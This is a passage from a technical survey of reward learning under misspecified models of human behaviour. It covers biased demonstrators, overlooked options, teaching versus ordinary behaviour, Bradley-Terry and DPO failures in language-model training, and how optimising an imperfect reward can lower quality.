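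A restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Suppose the designer limits rewards to between -10 and 10. In the garden, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can then change the total by at most about 0.1. That is too little to reverse a preference of 1, but enough to reverse a preference of 0.05. This limit would also distort the values of anyone who feels a hundred times more strongly about one thing than another.

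## What experiments with demonstrators found

Experiments can measure how much a learner loses when it misreads people in ordinary ways, which worst-case theorems don't show. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Many used simulated people because, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality*, nobody can check the learner's answer against a real person's true reward function without knowing what it is. An experimenter who inferred it from the person's behaviour would need the kind of assumption that the experiment was supposed to test.

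### People who plan badly

Chan and colleagues started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of what comes later and averages this total over the states s′ that might follow. It then takes the action with the highest average. Changing one part of the equation produces one bias. Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives Boltzmann rationality, inflating the probabilities of good outcomes gives optimism, and stopping the calculation after a few steps gives short-sightedness. The researchers simulated eight biases at various strengths in 20 small random environments, where the learner had to work out which of 64 reward functions a person had.

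Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced a learner's accuracy far more than the demonstrators' biases reduced the accuracy of a learner that modelled them correctly. In some cases, the learner with the wrong assumption would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

A 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice shows how this happens. It contains holes, which carry a 10-point penalty, and two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4 points. One simulated person plans at most four steps ahead. The top prize is too far away for her to consider, so she walks to the bottom one even if the top one is much better. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the bottom prize were nearly as good as the top one, or better, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality overrates the bottom prize.

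A simplified calculation, without ice or discounting, shows why keeping the prior can be better than updating on a wrong model. Suppose each prize is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 equally likely combinations, and the near prize is actually worth 1 and the far one 4. The prior gives this combination a probability of 4%. After she takes the near prize, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 lowers the probability to 0.4%. A learner that knows she takes any near prize worth more than 0 rules out the five combinations where it is worth 0, which raises the probability to 5%. She is also outside the tolerance that Skalse and Abate proved for the Boltzmann model, because the action she chooses most often isn't the best one.

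Demonstrators with a known bias sometimes revealed more about their values than perfect planners did. Suppose the far prize is worth 4, and the learner doesn't know whether the near one is worth 0 or 1. A perfect planner goes to the far prize in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the near prize only if it is worth something, so the learner can infer its value from her route.

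Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two other cars, whatever their reward. Those who planned three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared enough about speed to leave the road and overtake. The learner typically gave the true reward a probability of 25% after observing the far-sighted drivers, which is no better than guessing, and 50% after observing the short-sighted ones. In the random environments, every bias except one modelled on prospect theory helped the learner at some strength, given enough data.

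The learner doesn't always need a perfect model of the demonstrator's bias. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength outperformed one that assumed Boltzmann rationality by a wide margin. A learner that modeled a fixed planning horizon as steep discounting also outperformed the Boltzmann learner.

These comparisons may exaggerate the harm, because the Boltzmann learner kept β fixed at 10. A learner that also estimated β could have attributed some odd choices to noise and become less confident, as the narrower model of Alice did when she finally wrote her paper. A more recent approach uses examples with known rewards to learn how to infer reward from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) offers guarantees for this method even when people make poor choices, but only if new people behave like those in the examples.

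### Options the person did not consider

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies the mistakes a robot can make about what a person could have chosen, by comparing the person's real options with the ones the robot assumes. It introduces these mistakes with the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

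They tested each class in four simulated grids with patches of lava, using 24 randomly generated pairs of lists. The person demonstrated the best path according to their own list, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long walks. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. Regret is the reward the robot lost compared with using the right list, so a negative figure means the mistake happened to help.

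| Who has the best path on their list | The robot's list compared with the person's | Robot's confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Too short | Too high | 0.04 |
| Both | Too long | Too low | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | Too long | Usually too low | 0.23 |
| Only the robot | Partly overlapping | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, because the robot's belief often changed too little to alter its best path. The averages in the first two rows cancel because, when both lists contain the best path, the person picks it whichever list they have. Swapping the lists then turns a list that is too short into one that is too long, and the robot gains whatever it lost before the swap. The same argument explains the third row. But the cancellation requires the two errors to be equally likely, and real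 people may miss options much more often than they find ones the robot overlooked.

The worst-case loss in the last row was 24.7. Suppose the person can cross either 4 or 5 squares of lava, and picks 4 because they dislike it. The robot wrongly assumes that the options were 4, 1 and 0. The person then seems to have chosen the most lava available, so the model's fit keeps improving as their assumed liking for lava increases, without limit. If the robot's list had also included the path with 5 squares, the best-fitting reward would have been about +0.43 per square. The sign would still be wrong, but including the worse path that the person turned down would limit the error.

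A plausible bias also hurt the robot's performance. In a fifth grid, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, since this makes the worst class less likely. But a longer list contains something worse than the person's choice only if the person had at least two options. The woman who overlooked a dish on a website had one option on those visits, and the analyst who assumed she had two became nearly certain of the wrong preference. Freedman and colleagues also gave their robot only one demonstration, so a systematic error could not accumulate. If a person picks something that isn't on the robot's list,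 the robot can detect the mistake and fall back on a safe default, but this happens less often with a longer list.

Models of attention are meant to predict what people overlook. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan using only the objects they notice. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and ice made their car slip sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drove over one patch but avoided a second, where slipping risked hitting a parked car.

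The researchers then tried to recover three attention biases for each of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips per driver. They recovered a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because parked cars matter so much that drivers usually notice them despite this bias. The drivers' rewards were known in this test, but a reward learner would have to infer the rewards and biases together, the harder problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

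### People who may or may not be teaching

People who know that a robot is learning from them may act differently from people who are just doing a task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether a robot should assume that people are teaching on purpose. In their example, walking on the pavement is known to be fine, and a robot has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, an ordinary walker uses both surfaces equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

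Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. That probability falls to a third if the robot assumes an ordinary walker, and to zero if it assumes a teacher. If the person really is teaching, the robot that assumes an ordinary walker updates in the right direction, but too little. If the person is just walking, the robot that assumes a teacher becomes certain on weak evidence that grass is forbidden, and it is wrong if grass is in fact allowed.

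Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the combinations rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. a teacher, with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teacher, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour
3. an ordinary person, with a robot that expects ordinary behaviour
4. an ordinary person, with a robot that expects teaching

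When the person is teaching, expecting teaching is the robot's best response, so a robot that expects it does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour. Teaching is meant to help a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person. With an ordinary person, expecting ordinary behaviour is the best response, so a robot that does so does at least as well as one that expects teaching. A robot that wrongly expects teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour.

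They tested the ranking on an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own points. Others were told that another person would watch their demonstration, and that they would also be paid for the points this learner earned.

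As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with ordinary participants than the simpler robot did with teachers. But the simpler robot also did slightly better than the other robot with teachers, though not significantly so. One reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so as the model assumed. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the teachers, while the ordinary model fit better for 89.7% of the ordinary participants. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted normally, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the simpler robot's accuracy hardly changed.

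That explains only part of the result, since at 90% the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead. Milli and Dragan concluded that people differed from the teaching model in other ways, and that the simpler assumption was more robust to those differences. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either alone, but using it did not improve the robot's inferences.

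They also constructed a case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring rewards. Translated into walkers, three people like gardens and six like shops. Two of the garden lovers take the garden path and one takes the main road, while four of the shop lovers take the shopping street and two take the main road. An accurate model gives these frequencies. An inaccurate one has shop lovers take the main road two thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observed routes four times as probable. But if the learner assumes that both tastes are equally common, the accurate model gives the nine people's true tastes a joint probability of 0.125, and the inaccurate one gives them 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure.)

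The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets another error, in the learner's assumption about how common each preference is. Shop lovers are twice as common as garden lovers, and a learner that assumed this would do better with the accurate model, by 0.148 to 0.128. Improving one part of a learner can therefore make its inferences worse while another part is still wrong.

### Concerns the robot cannot represent

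Even a robot with a good model of how people choose can fail if it has no way to represent what they care about. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and its reward function includes height above the table but not the cup's tilt. A person pushes the arm to straighten the cup, and the push also changes the cup's height. The robot then learns a preference about height that the person does not have.

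*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) used the rationality parameter β to detect such cases. Designers usually fix β in advance, but this paper estimated it along with the reward, while keeping the overall size of the reward weights constant. The estimate of β is high if some combination of known features explains what the person did. It is low if every combination makes the person look almost random, which suggests that something is missing from the robot's model.

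For a physical correction, the estimate compares the person's push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features in the same way:

estimated β = k / [2λ × (effort of the actual push − effort of the gentlest push)]

Effort is the squared size of the push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose the actual push took 10 units of effort. If the gentlest equivalent push would have taken 9, the person was probably trying to change a known feature. If it would have taken 2, most of the effort went into something else, and the estimate is one eighth as high as in the first case. When the estimate is low, the robot learns less from the push.

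Twelve people then corrected a real robot arm in four tasks, two of which involved a feature missing from its model. In those two tasks, a robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001). In the other two, the methods did equally well. Participants also reported that the robot that estimated β learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach it. Estimating β stops the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

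Demonstrations by another twelve people showed how the method can fail. The researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model included only speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, the estimate of β was low, as it should be. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that people were avoiding the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow with more flexible reward models, which can fit almost any single demonstration, so detecting the mistake will require larger and more varied datasets. A low estimate of β also does not distinguish a missing feature from an incorrect Boltzmann formula.

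Demonstrations can fail to show how much a person cares about a feature, even when the feature is in the robot's model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright while moving it past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy to control the distance. The model multiplies each feature's weight by the attention she gives it, so it predicts the same behaviour whether the weight or the attention is zero. The robot looks for relevant features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

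In a study with twelve people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range among the test movements. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. But much of the gain came from another assumption, that people who had heard the explanation attended only to the feature it named. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the assumption was applied to all three groups, the differences between them were no longer significant.

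*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot discarded what it had inferred about the neglected features and asked people to choose between movements that differed in them. In simulations, the reward after five questions was 13% higher than with a standard way of choosing questions. If the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, it lost good information and needed more answers to recover it. In a study with twelve people, both discarding the earlier inferences and explaining what to attend to improved the learned reward, but the researchers had told the robot which features were neglected.

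### The errors compared

| False assumption | Direction of the error | Measured effect | Could the data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short-sighted person is Boltzmann-rational | Overrates whatever is close | Sometimes worse than keeping the prior, in simulations by Chan and colleagues | Sometimes, if the same prizes appear at different distances |
| The person considered the options on the robot's list | In the worst class, towards the opposite of the true reward | Mean regret of 2.06 in the worst class and 0.23 or less in the others, in simulations by Freedman and colleagues | Yes, if the person picks something not on the list; otherwise often not |
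| The person is teaching on purpose | Reads too much into what the person didn't do | Accuracy fell to 90% when 30% of simulated people did not teach, according to Milli and Dragan | Partly, but a model that fitted people better did not improve the inferences |
| The robot's features include what the person cares about | Attributes the behaviour to a feature the robot knows | Estimating β significantly reduced regret in the study by Bobu and colleagues | Often, unless a known feature changes along with the missing one |
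| The person attended to every feature | Treats neglected features as unimportant | Reward rose by 0.021 with explanations and fell by 0.018 without guidance, in the study by Merker and colleagues | Not from the original demonstrations alone, but the robot can ask |

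## Where the pairwise-comparison model fails in training language models

Developers who train language models on comparisons usually fit one Bradley-Terry reward model to many raters' choices. This works well only if one reward can represent everyone's preferences, a single curve relates differences in reward to the probability of each choice, raters notice what matters in an answer, and the language model can learn the behaviour that the reward favours. When one of these assumptions fails, the fitted reward can rank a worse answer above a better one, sometimes even with unlimited data.

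### One reward for many raters

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer answer A to answer B, by 1 unit of reward, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 10 units. If they all pick their favourite every time, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted difference in its favour is

log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41

The average of the raters' own differences is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

B has the highest average reward, although adding up different people's rewards is controversial. The fitted model ranks A above B because it counts each choice as one vote, however much the rater cares.

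Random mistakes can help, because people make more of them when they care less. If each rater instead follows the Bradley-Terry model with their own reward, those who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, and the others almost never do. A's share falls to 44% and the fitted difference becomes −0.25, which has the right sign but is much too close to zero. The help is limited because raters who strongly prefer B already choose it almost every time, so an even stronger preference would barely change the data. If 70% of raters mildly prefer A, the fitted reward is again higher for A, although the average difference is −2.3.

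In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices slightly improves the answers for most users but removes information that the others need to afford college.

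With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, they proved, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. With two answers, this is majority rule. With more, the ranking of A and B can depend on what else raters saw. Suppose the 60% who like A rank a third answer, C, last, while the 40% who like B rank C second:

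| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now ranks above A, though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. The new ranking happens to agree with the average reward, but a different third answer could have widened A's lead.

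Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If those who like A falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A comes first again.

One partial remedy is to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters were judging by different standards. In a test on a dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, this method detected the conflict without knowing which rater had which task. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. Asking people for numerical ratings would be more direct, because a standard regression on ratings converges to the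 average, but it requires everyone to use the scale in the same way.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In their model, each person's comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities and a rationality parameter β. For large β, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from comparisons alone is about β/2. With β = 10, a method with that guarantee could still achieve only about a fifth of the best possible average.

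Nash learning from human feedback achieves this guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. The standard method, which fits a single reward, does worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the language model close to its starting point, and it has no upper limit if developers don't draw the compared answers independently from one distribution. These are worst-case results, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how well the standard method does in the important case where the compared answers come from the starting model.

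### Choosing from a list

Some developers ask raters to pick the best of several answers instead of the better of two. The Boltzmann formula for such choices assumes that adding an option doesn't change the odds between the others. That assumption fails when some options are near-copies.

Suppose 60% of raters want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one, and they choose from one short answer and three detailed ones that differ only in wording. The short answer gets 40% of the choices and each detailed answer gets 20%, so the fitted reward is higher for the short answer by log(0.40/0.20), or 0.69. The pairwise-comparison model then predicts that the short answer would beat a detailed one in 67% of direct comparisons, when it would win only 40%.

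The fitted reward depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the list people choose from. If a language model writes mostly detailed answers, the votes for detail are divided among them, so each gets a lower reward, and training on that reward teaches the model to write short answers. Comparing the answers in pairs would avoid this error.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

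Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe exactly what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to when no reward function matches the data. It minimises

Σ (how often raters compare the pair) × D(true choice probability ‖ fitted probability)

where the sum runs over all pairs and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the pseudo-true value again, and the weights show that it depends on which answers developers choose to compare. In the example with three answers, B came first when raters compared every pair equally often. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B, A would come first.

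They also worked out when the model holds exactly. A set of choice probabilities fits the Bradley-Terry model if and only if somebody could have produced it by drawing preferred answers from one distribution, p₊, and rejected answers independently from another, p₋. The reward is then

r(answer) = log[p₊(answer) / p₋(answer)]

Developers can guarantee this condition, for example by having a strong language model write every preferred answer and a weak one write every rejected answer. An answer that is three times as likely to come from the strong model as from the weak one gets a reward of log 3, or 1.1. The Bradley-Terry model fits such data perfectly, but the reward measures how much an answer resembles the strong model's writing. If the strong model uses more bullet points, bullet points will raise the reward even if people don't like them.

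### Strong preferences and the link function

A reward model also predicts choices between answers that nobody has compared, by adding up differences in reward. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, showed that these predictions become unstable when preferences are strong. Suppose raters choose B over C 98% of the time. The table shows what a model infers about A and B from how often they choose A over C, using the logistic curve or a bell-curve distribution of errors:

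| Raters choosing A over C | Predicted to choose A over B, logistic | Predicted to choose A over B, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

A change of about two percentage points in the first column can move the prediction from a tie to near-certainty. (The paper prints 96% for the last logistic figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.) At 99%, the logistic prediction changes 22 times as fast as the probability it depends on. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that the prediction can be arbitrarily sensitive under any smooth, symmetric link function that rises towards certainty. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the prediction changes more than twice as fast as its input for about 7% of all possible pairs of probabilities.

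Small departures from the formula matter for the same reason. Suppose raters' true preferences match the last row, but 2% of their clicks are random. They then choose A over C 98.99% of the time and B over C 97.04% of the time, and the logistic prediction for A over B drops from 99.5% to 75%. Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers would fix this if developers knew the rate. Developers can also assume only strong stochastic transitivity, which doesn't require a particular curve, or try to estimate the curve from data.

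A learner that assumes the wrong link function can sometimes still converge to the truth. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that estimates the centre of a bell curve from pairs of samples and from a rater who always picks the more probable of the two. The learner wrongly assumes that the rater makes logistic errors, but its estimate still converges to the true centre because the curve is symmetric and the resulting errors on either side cancel. However, a learner that knows the rater never errs can do much better. With 100 times as much data, its error becomes about 100 times smaller, compared with 10 times smaller for the usual estimate.

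### What raters overlook

A nearly even vote may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to notice, such as having no invented citations. The Bradley-Terry model infers a small difference in reward in both cases. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates them by writing

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + b × (true difference in reward)

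Here b measures how much attention raters give to the difference, and η is any tendency to choose the first answer for other reasons, such as its position. If b is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by b, and the ranking is right.

If b varies between pairs, the ranking can be wrong even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0:

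| Pair | True difference | Attention, b | Raters choosing the better answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

For instance, B and C might solve a problem by the same familiar method, so the mistake in C is obvious, while A uses a method that raters find hard to follow. Raters prefer B to C so consistently that the fitted model ranks B above A.

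Developers can test for this kind of misfit by adding up the log-odds around a loop of answers. If a single set of rewards explains the choices, the sum is zero for every loop. Here, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from competing language models. The data covered 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single score (p = 0.008). This suggests that no set of single scores fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is only about 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for chance. The evidence weakens (p = 0.06) if ties count as half a win for each side. Uneven attention may not be the cause of the misfit, since the votes combine many people and questions.

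Passing the test doesn't show that the rewards are right. If all raters favour answers in a familiar format, the fitted reward includes a bonus for that format, and the loops still add up to zero. More generally, Xing shows that any rewards can explain a set of choice probabilities, given suitable values of b and η. This is a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem within the comparison model.

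Recording response times as well as choices may help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made almost 32,000 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive person responded six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice barely does. Xing suggests that developers record response times when people rate answers. However, someone who never suspects that a citation is false may choose quickly and wrongly, and an experiment with visible bars cannot show how often that happens.

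The reward model may also lack information that the rater has. A user may type "fine, thanks" because an answer helped or because they have given up, and a reward model given only that message must score both conversations the same. Inferring the user's state from the whole conversation can help, but *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* shows that errors in this inference carry over into the reward, even if people follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

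### Rewards a language model cannot express

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model until the model's own probabilities explain the raters' choices, and treats this quantity as an answer's reward:

λ × log(probability of the answer now / its probability before training)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If a language model could give every answer any probability, DPO would lead to the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising it. But language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO therefore learns the closest reward that the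 language model can express, and which reward is closest again depends on how often raters compare each pair.

Their example has three answers worth 2, 3 and 1. The language model has a single parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. With λ = 10 and unlimited comparisons, the results are:

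| Training method | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between the first and third answers | 0.1 | 1.97 |
| DPO, every pair compared equally often | −0.043 | 2.01 |
| Correct reward model, then optimisation | −0.05 | 2.02 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the first answer is better than the third by 1. It can represent this only by raising θ, which makes the best answer less likely and leaves the language model worse than before training. This happens even though the raters made no systematic mistakes and the Bradley-Terry model was true.

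Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, lets the fit add an adjustable amount to each answer's reward. It allows only combinations of adjustments that, used as rewards, would leave the language model unchanged to a first approximation. In the example, it can add 2.5 to the first two answers and 1 to the third. Raising the first two equally doesn't push θ in either direction. Subtracting these amounts from the true rewards leaves −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which the language model can express exactly, and the fit gives θ = −0.05, as a correct reward model would. In tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched human preferences on new data better than DPO did. The theory behind it assumes that λ is large, so that training changes the language model only slightly.

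### Optimising a reward that is mostly right

A reward can predict quality well on the answers a language model usually gives and still lead training astray. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible answers. The reward is 60% the answer's true chance of being acceptable and 40% a score for some irrelevant feature that raters happened to favour, such as a confident tone:

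| Answer | Probability before training | Chance of being acceptable | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward's correlation with acceptability is 0.88, because the third answer is rare. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

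| λ | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 74% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 78% |
| 0.005 | 55% |
| Approaching 0 | 40% |

Training helps at first, mostly by replacing the second answer with the first. As λ shrinks further, the third answer's slightly higher reward outweighs its rarity, and the model comes to give mostly that answer. A developer who checked only the correlation before training would not anticipate this.

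Gans recommends a larger λ when the reward may be wrong or the developer's aims may change. Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and use the reward to choose among several of its answers. This makes the criteria easy to change later but doesn't remove the error in the reward. If the developer draws 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the third answer is among them, and is chosen, 18% of the time. With 100 draws, it is chosen 87% of the time.

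### When the right order is enough

Some of these errors don't matter for some uses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the best one picks the same answer whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10, so a link function that only stretches the scale does no harm. Sun and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier, trained to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, can also learn the order. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this purpose.

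Another worry is that reward models have too little data. One leaderboard of language models used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models. In reward modelling, by contrast, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network can still learn the choice probabilities as the amount of data grows, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a numerical representation of the text.

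This is a good defence of choosing the best of a few answers, but it is weaker for training with a drift penalty, where the spacing of the rewards matters. If three answers start out equally likely and λ = 1, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give the best answer a probability of 67% after training, while rewards of 1, 2 and 10 give it more than 99.9%. The defence also requires the fitted order to be right. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that each answer has one true utility and that raters differ from it only by random biases that follow a particular distribution. In the first example, the 60% and the 40% value different things, and the fit puts their answers in the wrong order for anyone who wants the highest average.

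Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, proved that coming close to the best possible fit doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Suppose two answers are nearly synonymous, so every reward function the network can express scores them within 0.01 of each other, but raters always prefer the second. A network that gives both the same score has a loss of 0.693, which is within 0.005 of the best it could achieve (0.688), but it has learned nothing about which answer raters prefer.

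The order of near-synonyms rarely matters much, so this worst case is less serious than it sounds. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, with a smaller gap when the answers are similar in meaning. In their tests, DPO with this change won 58.5% of direct comparisons of answer quality.

### What more comparisons would cure

More comparisons of the same kind reduce sampling error. This largely solves the instability with strong preferences if the link function is right, because 1,000 comparisons easily distinguish a 99% preference, which produces about 10 dissenting choices, from a 99.99% preference, which probably produces none. Comparing A and B directly would require even fewer comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues found that learning is fastest when preferences are clear and the comparisons connect all the answers well, so comparing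 new pairs can help more than repeating old comparisons.

More comparisons can also make up for low attention if developers know how low it is and raters have no other bias. Suppose one answer is better than another by 1 unit, and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. Xing's lower bound is then 4 comparisons when b = 1 and 325 when b = 0.1. If attention is unknown and varies between pairs, no number of comparisons guarantees the right ranking.

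When a reward model has to infer the user's state, collecting more comparisons has diminishing returns. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but the error from bad inferences stays. According to *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, the number of comparisons at which the two errors become similar is roughly inversely proportional to the inference error. Cutting the inference error to a tenth therefore makes about ten times as many comparisons worth collecting.

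Several other failures call for a different kind of data. If raters always pick their favourite, the only way to learn that the 40% feel more strongly than the 60% is to ask how much they care. When people choose from a list that contains near-copies, the learned reward is wrong in the same way however many people choose, but having them compare the same answers in pairs would correct it. DPO's error in the three-answer example depends on the mix of pairs, so more comparisons between the first and third answers would not help, but comparisons that include the second would.

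How to fix a misleading reward like the one in Gans's example depends on where the error came from. If the reward model overrated the third answer because raters had rarely seen it, more comparisons that include it will lower its score. More comparisons won't help if raters favour a confident tone, because the reward model will just fit that preference more precisely.

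## Using structure without depending on it

A developer who doubts one part of a model can keep the parts they trust and let the data determine the rest. Examples include pre-training a network on a psychological theory, learning a demonstrator's biases from examples, and estimating β to detect missing features. Statisticians and economists have developed more general methods, which differ in which parts of the model they estimate from data, how much data they need, and which errors they can correct.

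### Letting the data choose the link function

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that choices depend on differences in reward, but drops the logistic curve:

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B))

Here Φ can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1. Economists have studied choice models with an unknown curve since the 1970s, mostly to estimate the parameters of a utility function. Kallus instead wants to train a language model to maximize average reward while staying within a set distance of its starting point.

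As in DPO, the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. If an answer's growth is its probability after training divided by its probability before, and λ is the penalty strength that uses up exactly the permitted drift, the best policy satisfies

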